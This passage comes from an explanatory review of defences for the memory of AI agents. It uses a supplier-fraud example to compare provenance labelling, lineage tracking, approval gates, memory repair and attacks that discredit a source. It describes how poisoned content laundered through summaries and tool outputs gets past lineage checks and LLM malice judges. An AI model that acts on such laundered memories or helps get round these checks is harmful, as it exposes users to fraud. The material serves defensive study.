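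Louck also wrote the baselines. The trust-scoring rule accepts a value if any supporting note looks harmless or if two notes agree on it. Louck presents this as the kind of scoring SuperLocalMemory does, but that system scores the past behaviour of the agent that wrote a note. The capability rule stands in for CaMeL and FIDES and assumes that everything in memory is clean. In *PerMIT*, Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026) rightly object that the rule's failure doesn't show that every use of those systems would fail.

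A fairer test of judging by content used a language model that rated each memory from 0 to 100 for malice. Louck varied the score at which the system blocked a memory, using three models, 81 laundered attacks and 27 legitimate actions:

| Blocking threshold | Legitimate actions allowed | Laundered attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 33.3% | 3.7% |
| 20 | 85.2% | 18.5% |
| 50 | 88.9% | 22.2% |
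| 75 | 100% | 25.9% |
| 100 | 100% | 55.6% |

No threshold blocked the attacks while allowing the legitimate actions, because the judge classified both as harmless text. This result is stronger evidence than the 68% figure because the judge could realistically have succeeded.

A separate set of tests removed parts of TMA-NM to see what each one does. The full system stopped every attack and completed 96% of tasks, the same completion rate as an undefended agent. Without origin labels, attack success returned to the undefended level, between 22% and 44% depending on how openly hostile the text was. Without elevation, the system still stopped every attack but completed only 77% of tasks, because it had no way to act on genuine outside information. Removing the log changed neither attack success nor task completion.

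Louck also ran TMA-NM around Mem0, whose rewriting had removed the speaker from every note in Kwon's tests. The origin record was stored outside Mem0, so consolidation couldn't alter it. Across six models, attacks succeeded in half of 96 trials without the defence and in none of 96 with it. Both versions allowed 95 of 96 legitimate actions. With only 96 trials, the true attack success rate with the defence could still be as high as 3.8%.

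### How many supporters should an action need?

Let k be the number of trusted parties required and m the number available. TMA-NM allows an action without asking the user if

m ≥ k.

With two supporters available, for example, an action goes ahead under k = 2 but needs the user's approval under k = 3. Attacks failed at every value from k = 1 to k = 4, though with only 18 trials per value. This doesn't show that one supporter is enough, because the attacker in this test had no trusted party on their side.

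Another test gave the attacker control of trusted parties. Controlling one wasn't enough to defeat k = 2, but 67% of attacks succeeded when the attacker controlled two independent ones. Raising k to 3 stopped those attacks. When the two parties shared an upstream provider, 67% of attacks also succeeded if the system counted them separately, but none did if it counted them as one. To count them as one, the system needs an accurate list of which parties depend on which others.

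Louck recommends two supporters for routine, reversible actions, at least three for large payments or changes to credentials, and a fresh approval from the user for the riskiest actions. A small accounts firm may not have two independent systems that hold its suppliers' bank details, let alone three. In practice, most changes would go to the bookkeeper for approval.

### The case for lineage

Louck's main complaint about MemLineage is that it estimates influence and falls back to "trusted" when it finds no strong link. One obvious fix is to refuse in unclear cases. Louck tested that on three models:

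| Rule | Attacks through summaries | Attacks through tools | Legitimate actions allowed, origin clear | Legitimate actions allowed, origin unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lineage, unclear means trusted | 78% | 74% | 100% | 100% |
| Lineage, unclear means refuse | 0% | 74% | 100% | 0% |
| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Refusing closed the route through summaries. The tool route stayed open because the hostile value arrived with a real link to a trusted tool.

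*MemLineage*'s simplest mode is better than this baseline suggests. It gives every item in the context a weight of 1, so paraphrasing can't weaken the link. Louck's first theorem covers links that depend on content, so it doesn't obviously apply to this mode. A developer can combine this mode with refusal when a note has no recorded parents.

Some of Louck's other results also rest on unfair comparisons with lineage. In a study that varied the style of the attacks, the lineage baseline let through 24.4% of openly hostile ones because it allowed the agent to act on memories whose source was correctly recorded but untrusted. MemLineage's gate is designed to block such actions.

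TMA-NM also needs lineage. For an agent's note to inherit the email's untrusted status, the software has to record that the agent had read the email. In step 2 of the payment check, TMA-NM allows the action if it finds no untrusted memory behind the value. If the software fails to connect the account number to the note, it makes the same mistake as MemLineage's fallback. One of Louck's supporting studies made this connection by matching text, but Louck acknowledges that an attacker could evade this by disguising the value.

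Louck accepts that a lineage system with origin labels that nothing in the text can alter would close the tool route, but counts it as a version of TMA-NM, so the remaining disagreement is mostly about names. It is more useful to distinguish links that software records from links that a model estimates. Recorded links are harder to attack, but they bring back label creep, because a note based entirely on the bookkeeper's instructions becomes untrusted if a stranger's email was also in the context. The benchmark doesn't measure how much useful memory a firm would lose this way.

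As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published reply from MemLineage, no independent replication of TMA-NM or PPMF, and no published attack on either. The closest outside support is modest and comes from *Ground Truth First* (2026), an evaluation of agent memory that identifies a leak in its own tests as one of the laundering routes Louck describes.

### When the first label is wrong

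Both schemes assume that the agent's software labels each item correctly on arrival. If the bookkeeper's own request leads the invoicing software to return text from the fraudster's email, TMA-NM labels the answer as trusted because the request and the tool are both trusted. Under PPMF, a tool's output inherits the level of any outside data the tool read, but the agent's software may have no record of what the tool read. The safest course is to leave such tools off the approved list.

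Text that the bookkeeper pastes into the chat also arrives through the user's channel, which TMA-NM trusts for payments. PPMF would do better here because it still requires a confirmation.

A correct label also doesn't make a claim true, as *Utility Under Attack* emphasises. TMA-NM restricts only what the agent does, so untrusted memories can still influence what it says. If the agent tells the bookkeeper that the supplier's account ends in 4471, the bookkeeper may type that number into a payment request, which then counts as the user's own instruction.

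Jiang and colleagues address several of these problems in PerMIT, a system mainly from AWS AI Labs, published in October 2026. It treats all tool outputs and pasted text as untrusted. Until someone approves the contents of an untrusted note, the planning model can't read it and works with an opaque reference instead, much as in FIDES. A separate model with no access to tools searches the hidden notes.

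Their proof covers runs of any length for a single user, and Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, has verified its core. If two runs start alike, and the user types the same requests, sees the same information and makes the same decisions in both, the agent behaves identically, whatever the hidden notes contain. A note can therefore influence the agent only through what appears on the approval screen. The theorem doesn't cover whether the user makes a good decision based on that screen.

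### What an approval is worth

All three schemes eventually send hard cases to a person. An approval raises an item's authority, but it adds evidence only if the person has checked something. A bookkeeper who phones the supplier has checked, but one who clicks "yes" because the supplier's name looks familiar has only repeated the claim in the email.

Nobody has measured how often people would check requests before approving them. Xu and colleagues exclude attacks that trick the user into a real confirmation and didn't study how people respond to many requests over time. In reporting results of 0%, Louck likewise counts an attack as stopped when the system refuses to act without approval. If the bookkeeper checks one request in ten, nine in ten fraudulent account changes that reach the approval screen would still go through.

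Jiang and colleagues came closest to testing this by running PerMIT with a gate that accepted every request. On Trojan Hippo, a benchmark of dormant attacks that steal data, the attack succeeded in 0% to 10% of cases across four models. This is encouraging for planted instructions, since the planning model never read the hostile text before making its plan. But it is little evidence about the supplier fraud, where the legitimate plan is already to pay and the attacker only needs the wrong number approved.

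They also let language models act as the gate, although a model that sees only the email can't replace the phone call. No attack succeeded with any of these gates, but some rejected so much legitimate material that the memory became less useful. For Kimi K2.5, the main usefulness score fell from 90 with a perfect gate to 50 with a small Qwen model as the gate.

Users might pay more attention to approval requests if there were fewer of them, and PerMIT reduces the number by remembering approvals. Once the bookkeeper approves an account number for the payment tool, the agent can use that number with that tool again without asking. Users can also share their approvals, and an entry with enough approvals needs no further check. In a simulated community of 120 users, sharing saved each user 2.36 approvals on average, or 38%. The simulation assumed how often reviewers would catch a bad entry, and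 the risk of accepting one rose when reviewers' mistakes were correlated.

Reusing approvals increases the harm a single mistake can do. PerMIT's approval covers an exact value and tool, but not the supplier, amount or date. If the bookkeeper approves the fraudster's account in April, the May payment can go there without another approval. TMA-NM would require approval again unless two trusted parties had since confirmed the number.

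## What should happen to stored memories when a source is discredited?

Suppose the bookkeeper approves the new account number in April, and in May the real supplier phones to ask why nobody has paid its invoice. The firm now knows that the March email was a fraud, but the agent graded its note before then. A grade can also become wrong because someone takes over an honest supplier's mailbox, or because a true fact goes out of date. The agent has also written other notes based on the one from March, so deleting that note isn't enough.

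### The fabrication notice

One of the sources who seemed to support Curveball's story of mobile weapons factories came through the Iraqi National Congress, an exile opposition group. In May 2002, the Pentagon's human intelligence service declared the source a fabricator and issued a notice, but it didn't recall the source's reports. Some months later, American intelligence analysts began using them again. The reports contributed to the October 2002 estimate and to Secretary of State Colin Powell's speech to the UN Security Council in February 2003.

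The presidential commission found that nobody had electronically attached the notice to the original reports. An analyst had to remember the notice and recognise that a report came from that source, which wasn't always obvious from the text. One division chief in the service knew about the notice and attended both meetings held to check Powell's speech, but raised no objection. He later said he hadn't known that the information came from this source.

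By 2005 the service had started reissuing a fabricator's reports with the notice attached. The agencies still had no system that tracked which sources each finished assessment had used, so they couldn't list the assessments that needed correcting. An agent's memory needs to link each source to the notes taken from it, and those notes to everything derived from them.

Curveball's own reports stayed in use longer. Some CIA analysts concluded by the end of October 2003 that he had made everything up, but the agencies recalled his reports only after CIA officers questioned him in March 2004. They waited partly because managers didn't want to disavow him and then find that his story was true. They could have attached a warning to the reports in October and decided later whether to recall them.

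### Which notes lose their support?

Database researchers call the remedy deletion propagation. A program withdraws an input, follows the lineage to everything derived from it, and removes whatever has no other complete route of support. After the supplier's call in May, the accounts agent's memory might contain these items:

| Memory item | What supports it | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| A. The supplier's account ends in 4471 | The March email | Withdraw |
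| B. The supplier has moved office | The March email, or the supplier's real invoice | Keep |
| C. The agent paid the April invoice to 4471 | The payment log | Keep as a record of the payment, but not as evidence for the account number |
| D. Routine: pay this supplier at 4471 | A and C | Withdraw |
| E. Summary: invoices are due on the 30th and go to 4471 | The bookkeeper for the date, A for the account | Rewrite without the account number |

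The firm needs item C to trace its money, so a program that deleted everything connected to the email would destroy useful evidence.

Item E is harder because each source supports a different half of it. A program that only counts the remaining sources would find one left and keep the whole summary, including the fraudster's number. *Agentic Unlearning* (2026) uses such counts to protect items that several memories share, and removes an item when its count reaches zero. Relying on counts is safe only if each remaining source supports the whole item.

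Counting also fails when notes support each other, as A and C would if the agent had later cited the payment in A. A safer program keeps only the notes that can be justified by original sources that have not been discredited.

The number of memories an agent loses when it removes a discredited source depends on how it wrote its notes. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes LinEra, which treats everything the model could see while writing a note as a source of that note. Forgetting 1% of conversation turns erased 73.0% of the derived memories when the model had summarised whole sessions, but only 3.8% when it had summarised four turns at a time.

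### Withdrawing first and rebuilding afterwards

*MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proposes taking every affected item out of use before repairing any of them. The system then tries to rebuild each item from sources that are still valid. It returns a rebuilt item to use only if the item passes its tests and any affected items it depends on have also been repaired. Item E would be unavailable for a while and then return with only the due date.

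Rebuilding costs computing time, so the system chooses the set of items that maximises

the sum of (wᵢ − λcᵢ) over the chosen items,

where wᵢ is the value of item i, cᵢ is the cost of rebuilding it, and λ sets how much cost matters. The system can choose an item only if it also chooses the repaired items that this one needs. In tests on two benchmarks, this recovered 91% to 94% as many items as trying to rebuild everything, at 57% to 76% of the cost.

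Six existing memory systems, including Mem0 and A-MEM, left 69.8% to 94.3% of the affected items available to the agent. MEMOREPAIR left none, which follows from its design as long as the lineage is complete. But it didn't restore most of the items it withdrew. After a deletion, it rebuilt 22.4% of the candidates for repair on one benchmark and 5.1% on the other. After a correction, which supplies new material to rebuild from, it rebuilt 45.1% and 33.1%.

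Incomplete lineage quickly undermines the method, because one missing link can hide a chain of later notes. When Zhao and colleagues dropped 1% of the links, 17.7% of the affected items stayed in use, and this rose to 61.8% with 5% of the links missing.

### Repairs that don't last

If the agent is in the middle of a task, the false content may already have spread beyond the store. *Forgetting Without Restarting* (2026) found that deleting the stored record changed nothing, because the content survived in the agent's summary, plan and cache. Rerunning only the affected steps removed it and required recomputing 133 tokens, compared with 1,235 for a full reset.

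Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, measured whether such repairs last. They built 150 cases in which a faulty memory had led an agent running on GPT-4o to a wrong answer, and identified the faulty memories for each repair method. They checked whether the agent's new answer was right, then asked it the same question again with the repaired memory. The fourth column below is the share of answers corrected multiplied by the share of those that stayed correct.

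| Repair method | Answer corrected | Failed again, of those corrected | Corrected and stayed correct | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the memories the agent retrieved | 34.0% | 43.1% | 19% | 4.1 |
| Clear the whole memory | 40.7% | 19.7% | 33% | 4.0 |
| Let a language model decide what to redo | 77.3% | 12.1% | 68% | 9.8 |
| Follow the lineage and redo selected steps | 85.3% | 26.6% | 63% | 5.7 |
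| Follow the lineage and redo every step | 84.0% | 7.1% | 78% | 24.0 |

The proposed method, in the fourth row, corrects the most answers, but the language model's repairs fail again slightly less often. The failures were concentrated among outdated facts, where 78.1% of corrected cases failed again. In a second test of 50 cases, most with several poisoned memories, the proposed method corrected 68.0% of answers and the language model corrected 26.0%. Only 5.9% of the proposed method's corrections failed again in that test.

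These results provide little evidence about how well the method cleans up derived notes. The method keeps a derived memory if it can trace any part of that memory to a sound source, so it would keep item E, including the fraudster's number. In the main test, it kept 141 of the 143 derived memories it checked and quarantined none. Repairing the agent's memory also cannot recover the April payment.

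### Isolation, rollback and expiry

*Always-On Agents* (2026) surveyed 435 works on persistent agent memory. It found 27 with any way to roll back, and none that reported how well recovery worked after corruption or what resources it used. The survey appeared in June, two months before the study by Wang, Yu and colleagues.

Bhardwaj's SuperLocalMemory can isolate every memory that a particular agent wrote. This would help if the agent itself were untrustworthy, but the accounts agent wrote both the good notes and the bad ones, so the firm would lose them all. The firm needs to isolate notes by source. Each SuperLocalMemory note also keeps the trust score it had when the agent wrote it. If a memory system instead stored one current grade for each source and looked it up at retrieval, changing that grade would regrade every note from the source.

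*MemLineage* keeps the links needed for a recall, but its recovery demonstrations repair a tool call without changing the stored memories, so the false note remains and can still influence the agent's answers.

A memory system can also save snapshots of the whole store, as ChronoMem does according to the survey that describes LinEra. Restoring a snapshot from February would remove the fraudster's note, along with everything true the agent had learned since. It could also restore a permission the bookkeeper had since withdrawn, so *Always-On Agents* argues that a rollback must not increase any memory's authority.

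Expiry dates suit facts that change on a known schedule, such as a price list. Bank account numbers don't change on a schedule, and if the old number expired, only the fraudster's would remain. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) describes DREAM, a system that gradually weakens suspicious memories while reinforcing harmless ones. Gradual weakening might suit a doubtful opinion, but an agent can still use a weakened account number for as long as it retrieves it.

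Even a complete deletion may not last if the fraudulent email is still in the mailbox. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026) points out that an agent can recover deleted information through searches, databases and links in old records. The firm would have to mark the email itself as fraudulent, or the agent might read it again in June and write the same note.

### When an agent fills its own memory with errors

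A store can also become unreliable without an attacker, because an agent that saves its answers may later use them as evidence. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) measures this in a store that only grows. The store starts with ten records of a financial figure for one invented company, and either one or nine of the records are false. At each of 150 steps, the software picks eight records at random, asks the agent for the figure, and saves the answer as a new record.

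When the memory store started with nine false records, 173 of 220 runs on five open-weight models ended with a mostly false store. In another 39 runs, the store largely recovered, ending with at most about 31% false records. The remaining eight runs finished in between, so an average over all the runs would describe almost none of them.

The agent's accuracy falls as false records accumulate, but this doesn't mean that the store has lost the truth. Chen and colleagues built stores that were 90% false and asked four models each question eight times, with a fresh selection of records each time. The models were right on 12.5% to 23.4% of single attempts. But the right answer appeared at least once in eight attempts for 62.5% to 75.0% of the questions. They write the score as

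score = C × s,

where C is the share of questions the store can still answer and s is how consistently the agent settles on one answer. Here only s had fallen, because no record ever leaves the store. Someone who took the low score to mean that the memory was worthless might erase it and lose the true records too. However, a right answer in one attempt out of eight doesn't tell the agent which answer to believe, and a store that discards old records really can lose the truth.

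Adding true records helped most early on. Adding one true record to a store of n records multiplies the false share by n/(n + 1), which cuts it by about 9% when n is 10 but by less than 1% when n is 150. When the researchers inserted 15 true records early, 20% of runs ended mostly false, compared with 40% when they inserted them late and 47% with none. By the time the supplier phones in May, withdrawing the bad notes would probably do more good than adding one correct note.

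Two familiar defences did poorly. Admitting only answers consistent with the existing records left about 99% of the store false once most records were false. Marking each record's source changed the outcome only when the marks correlated with the truth, and an outdated grade may not correlate with it.

The exact rates depend on random retrieval, which few real systems use. When the software instead retrieved the records most similar to the question, stores that began with 10% false records ended mostly false in 3.3% of runs, compared with 53.3% under random retrieval. Stores that began with 90% false records ended mostly false in every run.

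### Getting an honest source discredited

If one accusation can remove every memory from a source, an attacker may try to discredit a good source. The fraudster could write that someone hacked the supplier's mailbox in January and that the firm should ignore all earlier messages. If the agent obeyed, it would withdraw the old account number, and nothing in its memory would contradict the new one.

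As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a measurement of this attack on agent memory. Older research on reputation systems suggests that it could be effective. In the model that *Flow-based reputation* (2012) tested, unfair ratings meant to damage someone else had roughly ten times the effect of those meant to improve the attacker's own standing. *Sandi* (2024), which describes a system for reporting badly behaved senders, acknowledges that false reports look the same as valid ones.

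Penalising sources that appear to lie can make this worse. *A Survey on Reputation and Trust-Based Systems for Wireless Communication Networks* (2010) warns that a network which penalises inaccurate accusations may punish an honest messenger. SuperLocalMemory penalises contradictory writes, so once the fraudster's number was established in a shared memory, an agent that reported the supplier's true number could lose trust.

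Withdrawing fewer notes would limit the damage. If someone really took over the supplier's mailbox in March, the firm has reason to distrust the emails sent since then, but not the account number it received two years earlier. The agent should also require a trusted person to confirm an accusation before it withdraws a source's notes. Until then, the warning can put payments to the supplier on hold, but it shouldn't make the new account number easier to approve. An attacker could still delay payments with false alarms, but a delay is a smaller loss than a stolen payment, and the firm can resume payments if the agent has set the disputed notes aside instead of deleting them.
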